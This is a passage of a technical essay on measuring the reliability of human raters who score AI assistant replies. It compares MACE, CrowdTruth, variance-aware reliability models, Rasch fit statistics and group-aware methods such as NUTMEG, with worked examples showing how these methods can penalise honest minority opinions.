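The formula assumes that every item has one true answer and that a rater who tries always finds it, so it cannot represent someone who tries and honestly reaches a different answer. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic, but they wanted a model simple enough to estimate reliably without an answer key.

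Modelling annotators' habits helps to identify those who keep giving a common answer. Paun and colleagues studied an online game in which players labelled how phrases in a text refer to things, and some players had admitted to spamming. The spammers almost always chose the most common label, which gave them a median accuracy of 55%. The best spammer scored about 74% and the weakest established players about 59%, so no accuracy cut-off could have separated the groups cleanly. MACE gave one typical spammer a trust score of 0 and a 99% probability of choosing the common label, while a typical established player had a trust score of 0.92.

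A spammer's habit of repeating one answer is harder to detect when that answer is the most popular on nearly every item. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) simulated spammers who answered every question in a survey with the answer that was most common across the whole survey. That answer was also the most common one for most individual questions, so MACE treated it as correct and rated the simulated spammers as highly competent.

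On the pairs that split 70 to 30, MACE also treats the longer reply as the true answer. It gives a trust score of about 1 to honest raters who prefer longer replies and to the person who picks them without reading, and about 0 to both the honest dissenter and the coin-flipper. MACE penalises occasional dissent less, since someone who disagrees with the inferred answer on a tenth of two-option items still gets about 0.8. It keeps everyone's ratings and gives less weight to those from raters with low trust scores, but a weight close to 0 has almost the same effect as removing the rating.

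### CrowdTruth's worker quality score

CrowdTruth is a set of measures developed for tasks on which people can reasonably disagree. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) treats the rater, the item and the answer options as possible sources of disagreement. It uses the raters' answers to calculate a quality score between 0 and 1 for each rater, item and answer option. The method does not require each item to have a single true answer, but it assumes that good raters tend to give answers similar to those of other raters.

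A rater's quality score is the product of two averages:

worker quality = agreement with individual raters × similarity to the group's combined answers

When raters choose one of two options, agreement with another rater is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Similarity to the group is a cosine, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, a rater in the majority scores 0.92 and one in the minority scores 0.39.

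Both averages give less weight to items on which raters disagree. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) illustrates this with ten raters who split evenly on an item. The item gets a low quality score, so the raters get a smaller penalty for disagreeing. The average agreement with individual raters also gives more weight to raters with high quality scores. Because the scores depend on each other, the calculation starts with all of them at 1 and repeats until they stop changing.

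The discount only helps if some items are clearer than others. When every pair splits 70 to 30, every pair gets the same weight, so the weights cancel out. Each round also gives dissenters less weight, so agreeing with them counts for less in the next round. In a large pool where the same 30% always dissent, their quality scores fall towards 0, while the majority's rise to 0.92 and the coin-flipper's settles at 0.33. The pairs end up looking perfectly clear because the dissenters' answers no longer count.

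Adding clear pairs changes this considerably. The next table assumes that half the pairs still split 70 to 30, while all honest raters agree on the other half. The longer reply is better in half of the clear pairs.

| Rater | Matches a random honest rater | MACE trust | CrowdTruth quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, prefers the longer reply when opinion splits | 85% | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| Honest, prefers the shorter reply when opinion splits | 65% | 0.0 | 0.51 |
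| Picks the longer reply without reading either | 60% | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.0 | 0.28 |

CrowdTruth now ranks the honest dissenter above both people who don't read the replies, but so does raw agreement. This ranking comes mostly from the clear pairs, and the discount adds little. The discount first raises the dissenter's weighted agreement with other raters from 65% to 74%, but as dissenters lose weight, the disputed pairs start to look clearer and the figure falls back to 67%.

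MACE does worse here. The dissenter matches its inferred truth on every clear pair but on none of the disputed ones, which is 50% overall and no better than chance. The Dawid-Skene model has the same problem, so it gives no weight to the dissenter's answers, even on the clear pairs. Other models avoid this by allowing the true answer to differ between groups of raters.

A project that uses CrowdTruth to remove people also has to choose a cut-off. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), Dumitrache and colleagues used an earlier version of the scores and marked raters as spammers if their agreement fell outside one standard deviation for the task. They wanted to catch people who constantly disagreed without penalising dissent itself, and they checked a sample of the results by hand. But people with a stable minority taste also constantly disagree. If the same 30% of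 raters disagree with the rest on every pair, average agreement is 58% and the standard deviation is about 18 points, so the rule flags anyone who matches others less than 40% of the time. It therefore flags all the honest dissenters, who match others 30% of the time, but misses people who answer by coin flip, who match others about 50% of the time.

### Why a high score can mislead and a low one can be acceptable

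Reliability means that a measurement gives similar results when repeated, and validity means that it measures what it should. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. Suppose an assistant says Sydney is the capital of Australia, and nine out of ten raters believe it and give the reply a 5. Agreement is high, but the scores are wrong, and the rater who agrees least with the others is the only one who looked up the answer. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good data.

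Computational linguists often ask for an agreement score of at least 0.8, or 0.67 for some tasks. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020), in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, argue that such thresholds do not suit tasks where we should expect people to disagree. Whether someone would call a leopard yellow, for example, depends on where they draw the line between yellow and brown. When the three researchers labelled 154 statements about such properties themselves, their average agreement score (kappa) was 0.51, and it rose to only 0.72 after they discussed their answers. They never agreed on 23 of the statements.

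The thresholds are very demanding for questions of taste. If careful, honest raters split 70 to 30 on every pair of replies and the left-right order is random, alpha is only 0.16. They would have to split about 91 to 9 on every pair for alpha to reach 0.67, and about 95 to 5 for it to reach 0.8. A project that rejects data below 0.67 is in effect requiring its raters to have nearly the same tastes.

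Most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated agreement scores and tried to raise them, and felt that outsiders such as peer reviewers would not accept their data without high agreement. Several also acknowledged that annotators can agree on wrong answers.

A low score still needs explaining, and the pilot's repeated ratings and written reasons are better evidence of the cause than the score is.

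### Where these checks work

Agreement is useful evidence on objective questions because they usually have one right answer and many wrong ones. Careful people arrive at the same answer, while careless people give different answers unless they share a habit or a misconception.

The models also do well on tasks where experts have supplied the right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three such language tasks. With the better of two fitting methods, its trust scores correlated with raters' actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement and 0.13 to 0.80 for kappa. The 0.13 came from a task that nearly everyone got right, and kappa overcorrects for chance in such cases. In the game that Paun and colleagues studied, majority vote recovered 88% of the expert labels, MACE 93% and the Dawid-Skene model 94%. On two easier tasks, the models had little or no advantage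 over majority vote.

The helpfulness project can therefore use any of these methods on its factual questions, though a few of those questions may have two defensible answers. Uma and colleagues cite a study in which even experts disagreed over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective.

For opinion questions, test questions remain useful if they rule out only answers that no honest rater could give. Fleisig and colleagues suggest unambiguous test questions as an additional way to find spammers. The project could use ten plainly useless replies, such as instructions for boiling an egg when the user asked for the capital of Australia, and count any score above 2 as a miss. "Sydney" would be a poor choice for a useless reply, because many people sincerely believe it is the capital. The project could also add ten replies that answer a simple question correctly and clearly, and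 count any score below 3 as a miss.

Someone who enters the same score every time misses ten of these 20 questions, whichever score they choose. If the project removes raters with four or more misses, only about one random clicker in a thousand will remain. An honest rater who slips on 3% of questions has about a 0.3% chance of removal, and preferring short replies or plain prose doesn't change that. For comparisons, the project can include pairs in which the longer reply is obviously useless, to catch raters who always pick the longer one.

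Testing raters only on obvious cases can miss careless work. Some researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that test answers which do not represent the concept being measured will consistently miss problems, and a set of obvious cases is unrepresentative by design. A rater can pass every test by glancing at each reply and rejecting the absurd ones, then guess between 3 and 5 on everything else.

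## Judging each rating against the spread expected for its item

A project has to use its ordinary ratings as well to catch raters who pass the obvious test questions and guess at everything else. A score two points from the average is much stronger evidence of guessing on a reply that nearly everybody gives a 5 than on one that divides people. Nguyen and colleagues built their model of partly subjective ratings around this difference. It predicts the average and spread of honest ratings for each item, then compares every rating with that prediction.

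### The model

Every rating has a hidden indicator, Z. It is 1 if the rating is reliable, meaning it reflects the item, and 0 if the rater gave it without regard to the item. Each rater has a reliability θ, the probability that any one of their ratings is reliable.

- Z is 1 with probability θ and 0 with probability 1 − θ.
- If Z = 1, the rating comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which depend on the item.
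- If Z = 0, the rating comes from a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance s, whatever the item.

Two formulas predict μ and σ from a list of the item's features, x:

μ = w · x

σ = exp(v · x)

For a phone video, x records the app, the processor speed, the number of processor cores and the speed of the graphics chip. The model learns a weight in w and another in v for each feature, multiplies the features by their weights and adds up the results. The exponential keeps σ positive. Because σ measures how much honest people differ, it stays above zero however many ratings the project collects. In most models that infer a true label, uncertainty about an item would disappear with enough ratings.

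Nguyen and colleagues centred the unreliable ratings on 3 because they guessed that people who skip the task avoid 1 and 5, since those ratings could be far off and easy to spot. They chose the normal distribution for convenience, although it allows impossible ratings such as 3.7 or 6. *Generalized Score Distribution* (2019) proposes a distribution that allows only the five scores and, like the normal distribution, has one parameter for the mean and one for the spread.

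The paper is inconsistent about θ. In its first equation, θ is the probability that a rating is reliable, but one sentence describes θ as the proportion of disingenuous ratings. Equation 21, which updates θ in a later version of the model, also swaps the counts of reliable and unreliable ratings. An implementation should use the first equation's definition throughout.

### What one rating reveals

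The probability that a particular rating is reliable follows from Bayes' rule:

P(reliable) = θ × f / (θ × f + (1 − θ) × g)

Here f is the height of the item's own normal curve at that rating, and g is the height of the curve for unreliable ratings. Suppose a rater has θ = 0.8 and unreliable ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A clearly good item has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while a middling item has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 1.1.

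| Rating | Probability of being reliable, clearly good item | Probability of being reliable, middling item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 69% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 78% |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 77% |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 78% |

A 3 on the good item is almost certainly unreliable, because f is 0.00004 while g is 0.40. On the middling item, f is 0.36, so a 3 barely changes the 80% starting probability that the rating is reliable. A 5 on that item raises the probability to 88%, because in the model, people who skip the task tend to avoid the ends of the scale.

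Ratings on clear items therefore provide most of the evidence about whether a rater is acting in good faith. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rater always does the task and a 20% chance that they never do. Twenty 3s in a row on middling items like this one would lower the 80% to about 30%, while a single 3 on the good item would lower it to 0.04%.

The 0.04% is too low, because a normal curve gives almost no probability to honest mistakes or unusual opinions. If 1% of honest raters would give the good item a 3, the probability that such a rating is reliable would be about 9%. That is still a strong warning, but a project should not remove a rater over one such rating.

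### From ratings to a score for each rater

The calculation has to estimate the raters' reliability and the items' means and spreads together, because each depends on the other. Nguyen and colleagues use expectation maximisation, the same kind of back-and-forth procedure as in the Dawid-Skene model:

1. Set every θ to 0.8, and take starting values for w and v from ordinary regressions on the ratings.
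2. For each rating, use the formula above to calculate t, the probability that it is reliable.
3. Refit w and v, giving each rating a weight of t. Set s to the average squared distance of ratings from 3, giving each a weight of 1 − t.
4. Update each rater's θ and return to step 2.

The paper gives no formula for updating θ, but the standard one for this kind of model averages t over the rater's ratings. When the model refits the means, it also divides each rating's influence by σ², so at equal t, a rating of the good item in the example counts about 7.6 times as much as a rating of the middling item. To avoid overfitting, the researchers updated w in only three rounds and v in only one.

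θ can be unstable when a rater has given few ratings. Suppose someone gives the good item a 3 and three middling items a 3, a 4 and a 5. The average of t is 0.62, so θ drops from 0.8 to 0.62. At that value the middling ratings look less trustworthy too, and the next round lowers θ to 0.50. If the rounds continued with the item predictions fixed, θ would fall to 0, although three of the four ratings were unremarkable.

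A Bayesian version of the model guards against this by starting each rater with a Beta(8, 2) prior. This has the same effect as ten earlier ratings, eight of them reliable, so the rater in the example ends up with a θ of about 0.74. The exact calculation is no longer simple, so the researchers use an approximation called variational inference, which updates a whole distribution for each θ. The distribution is narrower for a rater with 100 ratings than for one with 10, so its width shows how far the project can trust the estimate.

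### The test on phone videos

The dataset contains 24,132 ratings of 370 configurations (each an app running on particular phone hardware) by 3,241 people on Mechanical Turk. Nguyen and colleagues used 60% of the configurations for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They first treated all ratings as reliable. Under that assumption, letting the spread vary improved predictions of the variance greatly and of the mean slightly.

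Nobody knew which of the real raters had cheated, so the researchers simulated cheating. They paid ten people to enter 20 ratings each without watching a video, as if pretending to do the task. Few of these 200 false ratings were 1 or 5, as the model assumes, though 2 and 4 were slightly more common than 3. In the standard test, they picked 10% of raters at random and replaced 80% of those raters' ratings in the training data with ratings drawn from the false ones. In further tests, they varied both percentages and used less training data.

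The baseline used two separate linear regressions to predict the mean and variance of new configurations. It identified cheats by each rater's average deviation, the average distance between their ratings and the items' mean ratings. This measure doesn't account for how divisive an item is. With the numbers from the worked example, honest ratings of the middling item are 0.88 from the mean on average, while ratings by someone who ignores the item are only 0.81 away. A cheat who happened to see only middling items would therefore look better than an honest rater of the same items.

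The standard version of the model beat the baselines at predicting means, predicting variances and finding cheats. The regressions got worse quickly as the researchers added simulated cheats, while the model stayed accurate. With no simulated cheats, the model did about as well as the regressions on variance and slightly better on the mean.

The Bayesian version predicted variances best but was worse than the standard version at finding cheats, and sometimes worse than average deviation. Nguyen and colleagues blame the prior, which is plausible because it counts for as much as ten ratings, while the average rater gave only about seven, and fewer in the training data. A cheat with three ratings would therefore keep a θ fairly close to 0.8. The researchers suggest using the two versions together. If the aim is to remove people, the Bayesian version's gentler estimates have an advantage that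 the detection results do not reflect, because an honest rater with one odd rating is less likely to end up with a θ near 0.

The test favours the model because the simulated cheats ignored the video when they gave a false rating, as the model assumes. That assumption doesn't cover someone who watches for five seconds and enters a plausible 4, and real spammers behave in several other ways. The researchers also assumed that all the original ratings were honest. To check this, they removed the raters with the highest average deviation, up to 20% of all raters, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But average deviation is a poor way to find careless raters of middling items, so some could have remained.

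All the evidence comes from one dataset with about 65 ratings per item. The sparsest test used around 12 ratings per item, four times as many as a project that collects three. The model can partly make up for having fewer ratings by pooling items with similar features, if those features predict how people will rate the items.

### When honest raters still lose

A spread that varies by item protects raters who occasionally dissent on divisive items, but not always those who dissent consistently. Suppose 70% of honest raters give long replies a 4 and short ones a 2, while the other 30% do the reverse. A long reply then has a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.92. A score of 2 has a higher density under the curve for unreliable ratings (0.24) than under the curve for honest ones (0.14), so every rating the minority gives counts slightly against them. If the item predictions and s = 1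 stay fixed, then with enough ratings the minority's θ falls to 0 and the majority's rises to 1.

Adding clear replies changes the result. If both groups score half the replies 5 in 80% of cases and 4 in the rest, the minority's θ settles at about 0.87. The majority's θ stays at 1, and a rater who draws every score from the unreliable curve gets about 0. On a similar mix of clear and divisive pairs, MACE gave honest dissenters a trust score of 0. The helpfulness project should therefore make sure every rater sees plenty of clear replies, both good and bad.

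The model also assumes a single centre of opinion for each item. If half the raters score a reply 1 and half score it 5, the fitted curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With θ = 0.8, a 1 or a 5 has a 90% probability of being reliable, so the model penalises neither group. But a 3 still gets 67%, although no honest rater gave that score, so the model misses cheats who choose it. Models with several groups of opinion can represent such a split directly.

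The model misjudges strict raters because it has no term for severity. Someone who scores everything a point lower than others do will give the good item a 3 about one time in five, and the model will classify nearly all of those 3s as ratings made without regard to the item.

### What could stand in for phone hardware

Hardware specifications suit the model because they exist before anyone rates the video and affect how smoothly the app runs. For replies from an AI assistant, a project could record the type of request, the length and layout of the reply, whether it refuses, and whether it passed the separate factual questions. Ratings of a correct one-line answer to a factual question should have a high mean and a small spread, while ratings of a refusal of a borderline request should have a large spread.

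A language model can also supply features. As it processes a reply, it represents the text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) turns the last hidden state into a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues used the same form, with phone hardware in place of text.

Predicting how divisive a reply will be is much harder than predicting how good it is. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of human ratings and tested whether the models could pick out pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. Their two methods scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the predicted spread for a reply is too small, the reliability model will count honest dissent as bad faith. A project that uses these predictions should set a minimum for σ and have a person read the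 replies that count most heavily against a rater.

The better of the two methods on HelpSteer2 predicted the probability of each score from 1 to 5 instead of a mean and a variance. Those probabilities could replace the normal curve in the reliability formula. The formula could then flag a 3 as suspicious when a reply is expected to get mostly 1s and 5s, which it cannot do with a normal curve. With either version of the formula, the project should predict each item's ratings with a model trained on other raters' scores, so that a careless score does not affect the prediction used to judge it.

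Comparisons between replies alone cannot supply the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every reply's mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They fix the scale by also asking whether each reply exceeds two set levels of quality. If 84% of raters would place a reply above level 3 and 50% above level 4, the only normal curve that fits has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores from 1 to 5 already contain this information, which is a reason to collect some even in a project that mostly uses comparisons. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the levels from other reward models or AI judges, so the resulting spreads need checking against human ratings.

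Scores from AI judges could also serve as features, but not as a direct replacement for human means and spreads. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models label social media comments for hate speech on a scale developed with human raters. The models ranked comments in nearly the same order as people (correlation 0.92), but differed from people in severity and in how they used the answer options. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with each other (0.76) even though their use of the five answers did not follow the intended order. A small spread among AI judges is therefore poor evidence that people will agree.

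If no useful features are available, a project can estimate σ from the mean. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* fits the SOS parameter *a*, described earlier, to a whole experiment. The variance is then *a* × (mean − 1) × (5 − mean). With a typical *a* of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.39 at a mean of 4.8 and 0.89 at a mean of 3.2. This estimate accounts for the limits of the scale, but it is the same for any two replies with the same mean.

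### Other models that let the spread vary

Two months after the phone study, Netflix released a model that needs no features. Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, treat a rating of a video as its quality plus the rater's bias plus random variation, where

variance of a rating = rater's inconsistency + ambiguity of the content

The model assigns one ambiguity value to all compressed versions of a scene. The helpfulness project could likewise assign one value to all replies to a prompt. The bias term keeps strict raters from appearing unreliable, but a rater with stable, unusual tastes will still appear inconsistent. In one Netflix dataset, a software fault had scrambled four people's scores, and the model estimated very high inconsistency for all four. Its estimate of ambiguity was highest for a scene of a toddler by a fountain, which the researchers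 already knew was hard to judge.

A follow-up paper, *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020), dropped the ambiguity term because the estimates were faster and more stable without it. The simpler model fitted 22 datasets better than plain averages and two industry procedures did. Those comparisons do not include the 2016 model, so they do not show how much the ambiguity term helps in scoring raters.

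One of those procedures, the broadcasting standard BT.500, already compares each score with the spread for its own item. On items whose scores roughly follow a normal curve, it flags scores at least two standard deviations from the mean. It rejects a rater if at least 5% of their scores are flagged and the flags are fairly evenly divided between high and low scores. The second condition avoids rejecting raters who are merely strict or lenient, but on the scrambled data it also left in one of the four corrupted raters. The 5% limit leaves little margin for honest raters, since about 4.6% of their scores would be flagged if those scores followed the normal curve.

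Educational testing uses a similar check with the Rasch models described earlier, which predict a variance for each score as well as its expected value. *TopicResponse* (2016) describes two measures of how well the scores fit:

outfit = average of (squared error / expected variance)

infit = sum of squared errors / sum of expected variances

Infit and outfit should both be about 1. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) kept only those raters of English learners' work who had an infit between 0.5 and 1.5. The reliability of the scores rose, as one would expect after removing the raters who fit least well.

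Infit gives more weight to items with a large expected variance, so it can miss guessing that clear items would reveal. Suppose someone rates one clearly good item and nine middling ones by drawing scores from the curve for unreliable ratings, and the items all have the means and spreads in the worked example. Their infit will average about 1.2, which is within the accepted range, but their outfit will average about 3.4. A project looking for bad faith should also check outfit, although one honest mistake on a clear item can also raise it sharply.

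Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used such fit statistics to remove poor raters from among Mechanical Turk workers. They wanted each rater to be consistent, but expected strict and lenient raters to give different answers. Each person labelled 26 comments on ten questions, giving about 260 answers, compared with about seven per rater in the phone study. Six of the 26 comments came from a shared reference set, so the researchers could compare people who otherwise saw different comments.

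Some recent work on preference data still ignores differences between items. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate raters' reliability much as Dawid and Skene did, giving each rater one set of error rates for all pairs. They argue that the model does not unfairly penalise a rater who happens to get many ambiguous pairs, because it estimates the true preferences at the same time. This helps when the model is unsure which reply is better, since it then divides the likely error between raters on both sides. But when many people rate a divisive pair, the method, like the Dawid-Skene model, treats an honest minority as mistaken.

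## Scoring raters when groups hold different views

The phone-video model assumes that opinion on each item has a single centre, so it can score raters who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable. Jin and colleagues criticise it because a single normal curve is a poor fit for ratings with several peaks.

*STABLEVAL* (2026), a newer method for evaluating AI systems, also treats a stable difference of opinion as a pattern of errors, because it estimates each rater's error rates much as Dawid and Skene did.

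The alternative is to compare raters with people who share their view, which requires some way of finding those people.

### Schools of thought

*Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012) scores raters by how many others answer as they do. A school of thought is a group of people who give similar answers to a task. The method assumes that reliable raters usually belong to large schools, and that answers to a clear task form a few tight clusters.

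For each pair of raters, the method calculates the probability that they belong to the same group on a task. The probability falls as their answers move further apart. Adding up one rater's probabilities gives the expected size of that rater's group, so nobody has to decide in advance how many groups there are. The method then looks for the reliabilities and clarities that best fit

expected group size = rater's reliability × task's clarity

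Tian and Zhu advise combining several questions into one task, which can keep random raters from ranking above honest raters who hold a minority view. Suppose 70 raters always prefer the longer of two replies, 30 always prefer the shorter, and one more flips a coin. On a single pair, the coin-flipper is equally likely to join either group. The coin-flipper's average group size is therefore about 50, which ranks above the honest minority's 30. If a task consists of 12 pairs, the coin-flipper's pattern of answers will almost certainly match nobody else's. The group sizes are then about 70, 30 and 1, so the honest minority ranks well above the coin-flipper.

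The method still ranks the minority below the majority, however careful its members are. In one of Tian and Zhu's tasks, people counted the humans in a picture of 65 small human-shaped figures. Some answered 0, presumably because they thought drawings did not count as humans. That reading is defensible, but the method always ranks these people below those who answered 65, because there are fewer of them.

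The researchers tested the method on nine picture tasks that 402 people completed on Mechanical Turk. They estimated each rater's reliability from five tasks about recognising objects and choosing beautiful images, then compared raters' answers on four counting tasks. In most comparisons, the counts varied less among the most reliable raters than among the least reliable. The true counts were 65, 5, 8 and 27. The ten most reliable raters averaged 65, 5, 8 and 26, while all raters together averaged 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9. This is good evidence that the scores reflect care on objective questions. It is weaker evidence about taste, since on the beauty tasks almost everyone gave a different answer, leaving almost no groups of like-minded raters.

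The method also requires every rater to complete every task, because it needs a group size for each combination of rater and task. No large labelling project meets this requirement, but the helpfulness project could still use the method on a shared set of replies, such as the 40 from its pilot.

### Separating difficulty from preference

A 60-40 split on a single question could mean that the question is hard or that it has two good answers. If the same people are in the minority together on many questions, they probably share a preference, whereas difficulty tends to produce a different minority each time. Jin and colleagues based a model on this difference, and it does not need every rater to answer every question.

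The model has two stages. In the first, each rater draws on one of a small number of shared preferences, which determines how likely they are to see each option as correct. In the second, the rater may fail to give the answer they would consider correct. The probability that they succeed is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − expertise))

A rater gives their own correct answer 88% of the time when their expertise exceeds the question's difficulty by 2, and 12% of the time when the difficulty exceeds their expertise by 2, which allows for deceptive questions. Expertise therefore measures how well a rater reaches an answer that fits their own preference.

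An early version of the model could attribute any disagreement equally well to difficulty or to preference. Limiting raters to a few shared preferences solved this. If every rater could have a private preference, someone clicking at random would look like someone with very unusual tastes.

The model was tested by hiding some answers and predicting them. On all four objective datasets, such as identifying dog breeds, one shared preference predicted better than two. On all ten partly subjective tasks, including judgements of fashion and beauty, two predicted better than one, as expected, and a third never helped. The gains were small, between 0.002 and 0.021 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Two preferences can produce more than two groups, because raters mix them in different proportions. The model found three groups for recognising sky and four for judging beauty.

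The model also recovered the datasets' official answers slightly more often than five single-truth methods, beating the best of them by 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For this test, the researchers used the largest group's answer as the model's answer, so the result shows that the model finds mainstream answers well. They note that the answer of the group with the highest average expertise might be a better choice when a minority of experts disagrees with everyone else. None of the tests checked whether the model scored minority raters' expertise fairly.

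A group can also share a mistake. Tian and Zhu describe a large group who said that a view of space from the Moon did not show sky. Jin and colleagues used the same set of images, and their model rated what appears to be the same picture as hard but not very subjective. They considered this reasonable because novices might not recognise an extraterrestrial sky. The dissenters therefore count as a school of thought under Tian and Zhu's method, while Jin and colleagues' results suggest that they got a hard question wrong. The raters' written reasons would be better evidence than either model of whether they held a different view or made a mistake.

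### NUTMEG: a true answer for each group

A project that already knows something about its raters can use that information to group them. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE in this way. Their model needs each rater to belong to one known group, such as an age band. It estimates a true answer to each item for each group, and a competence θ for each rater:

P(rater gives answer a) = θ × (1 if a is true for the rater's group, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

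As in MACE, ξ describes the rater's habits when they are not trying. The only change is that the true answer depends on the group, so a rater can disagree with most people and still have a θ close to 1. The prior for θ favours values near 0 and 1, on the assumption that most people either usually give the correct answer or rarely do.

Suppose the helpfulness project compares replies to coding questions, and most of its raters are professional programmers. On 12 of 20 pairs, beginners and professionals prefer the same reply. On the other eight, professionals prefer a short answer and beginners prefer one that explains each step. One beginner reads carefully and makes one mistake, on a pair where the groups agree. Another rater, also registered as a beginner, chooses at random.

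| Rater | Matches the professionals | θ against professionals | Matches the beginners | θ against beginners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful beginner | 11 of 20 | 0.1 | 19 of 20 | 0.9 |
| Random clicker | 11 of 20 | 0.1 | 9 of 20 | 0 |

The θ values are based on the assumption that someone who isn't trying picks each reply half the time, so the share of matches is θ + (1 − θ) / 2. The two raters look equally bad when judged by the professionals' answers, which are also the majority's, but when judged by the beginners' answers, one is excellent and the other is no better than chance.

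### How well NUTMEG works

Ivey and colleagues first tested the model on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. They created 150 raters, with 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 two-option items with five ratings each. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from 0 to 100%, and the average rate of random answers from 0 to 25%.

The single-truth methods, including majority vote, Dawid-Skene and MACE, recovered the majority's answers well but made more errors on the minority's answers as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the answers for both groups. Its estimates of rater competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

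The correlations were similar for members of the majority and the minority, but MACE could still have scored one group less fairly than the other. Lowering every minority member's score by the same amount would leave the correlation within that group unchanged. Comparing the groups' average scores would test fairness more directly.

Accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as random answers rose from none to 25%. Random answers also distorted NUTMEG's estimate of how often the groups disagreed. The estimate was too high when they rarely disagreed and too low when they nearly always did. A project team could therefore mistake careless answers for a difference between groups that share the same tastes.

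The size of the minority matters even more. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and 10% of answers were random. The table gives NUTMEG's accuracy at recovering the minority's answers.

| Ratings per item | Minority is 10% of raters | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

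The two groups agree on 80% of the items, so using the majority's answer for everyone would be right for the minority about 80% of the time. With three ratings per item, NUTMEG does worse than that when the minority makes up 10% or 20% of raters, mainly because many items have no ratings from the minority. With a 10% minority, this is true of 73% of items. NUTMEG fills in the minority's missing answers using items on which the other groups gave the same answers, which is little better than guessing when the minority's ratings are so sparse.

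In their third experiment, Ivey and colleagues used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from the POPQUORN dataset. They reduced the five-point scores to two options and ran NUTMEG separately for age, education, gender and race. They then trained language models on the resulting labels and tested how well the models predicted ratings from people in each group who had not contributed to the training data.

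For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the original ratings, except when the groups were based on race. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly. The researchers read some of the comments and found disagreements that demographic groups did not explain, such as whether "What a gem!" was sarcastic and whether friendly swearing was offensive.

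The politeness result supports using groups, but it does not show how much the competence scores contributed. The models trained on majority votes or MACE's labels gave every group the same prediction, while the NUTMEG models could predict differently for each group. A majority vote within each group would have been a fairer comparison. The dataset may also have contained unusually few bad raters, because its creators had already used MACE to exclude some, as Fleisig and colleagues note.

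### Finding groups from the ratings

Many projects have no information about their raters except an ID number. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group raters by how often they agree. For tasks with one label per item, they calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters, treat 1 − kappa as the distance between them, and group the raters with a standard clustering method. In one set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, this divided 11 raters into groups of three, three and five.

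The researchers collected 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Most did not require grouping because every rater had labelled every item. The researchers report 15 datasets on which they clustered raters. They trained one model per group and had the models vote. On nine of the 15 datasets, this vote beat both a model trained on majority labels and a vote among models of individual raters. Other ways of combining the groups often did even better.

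However, the test counted the overall majority's label as correct. It shows that clustering can help to predict what most people will say, perhaps because each group supplies more training data than one person does, but not that the clusters correspond to real differences of view. The method also takes the number of clusters from the smallest number of raters per item, usually three, so it finds three groups even if everyone shares one view. It has no step for removing raters who click at random, so it assigns them to groups too.

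Clustering also requires that raters have judged the same items. Suppose 300 people share the work of rating 3,000 replies, and each reply is rated by three of them. Each person rates 30 replies, but two people chosen at random have on average only 0.2 replies in common, far too few to measure their agreement. A project that wants to infer groups should have everyone rate a shared set that includes replies likely to divide opinion.

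Using the same ratings to form the groups and to score the raters can also inflate the scores. Suppose two groups give opposite answers on 20 pairs, and a project assigns a rater who answers by coin flip to whichever group they match better. That rater will match the group on about 59% of the pairs on average, and on more if there are more groups to choose from. On new pairs, the average will be 50%. The project should therefore form groups using one set of items and score raters on another.

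### Does background predict opinion?

The most serious objection to grouping by background is that people with the same background often disagree. In the coding example, suppose 30% of the beginners share the professionals' taste for short answers. NUTMEG will treat the other beginners' view as the group's truth. A careful member of that 30% then matches the group on only 12 of 20 pairs, which gives a θ of 0.2. The original problem recurs within the group, and this rater would have scored higher under a single-truth method.

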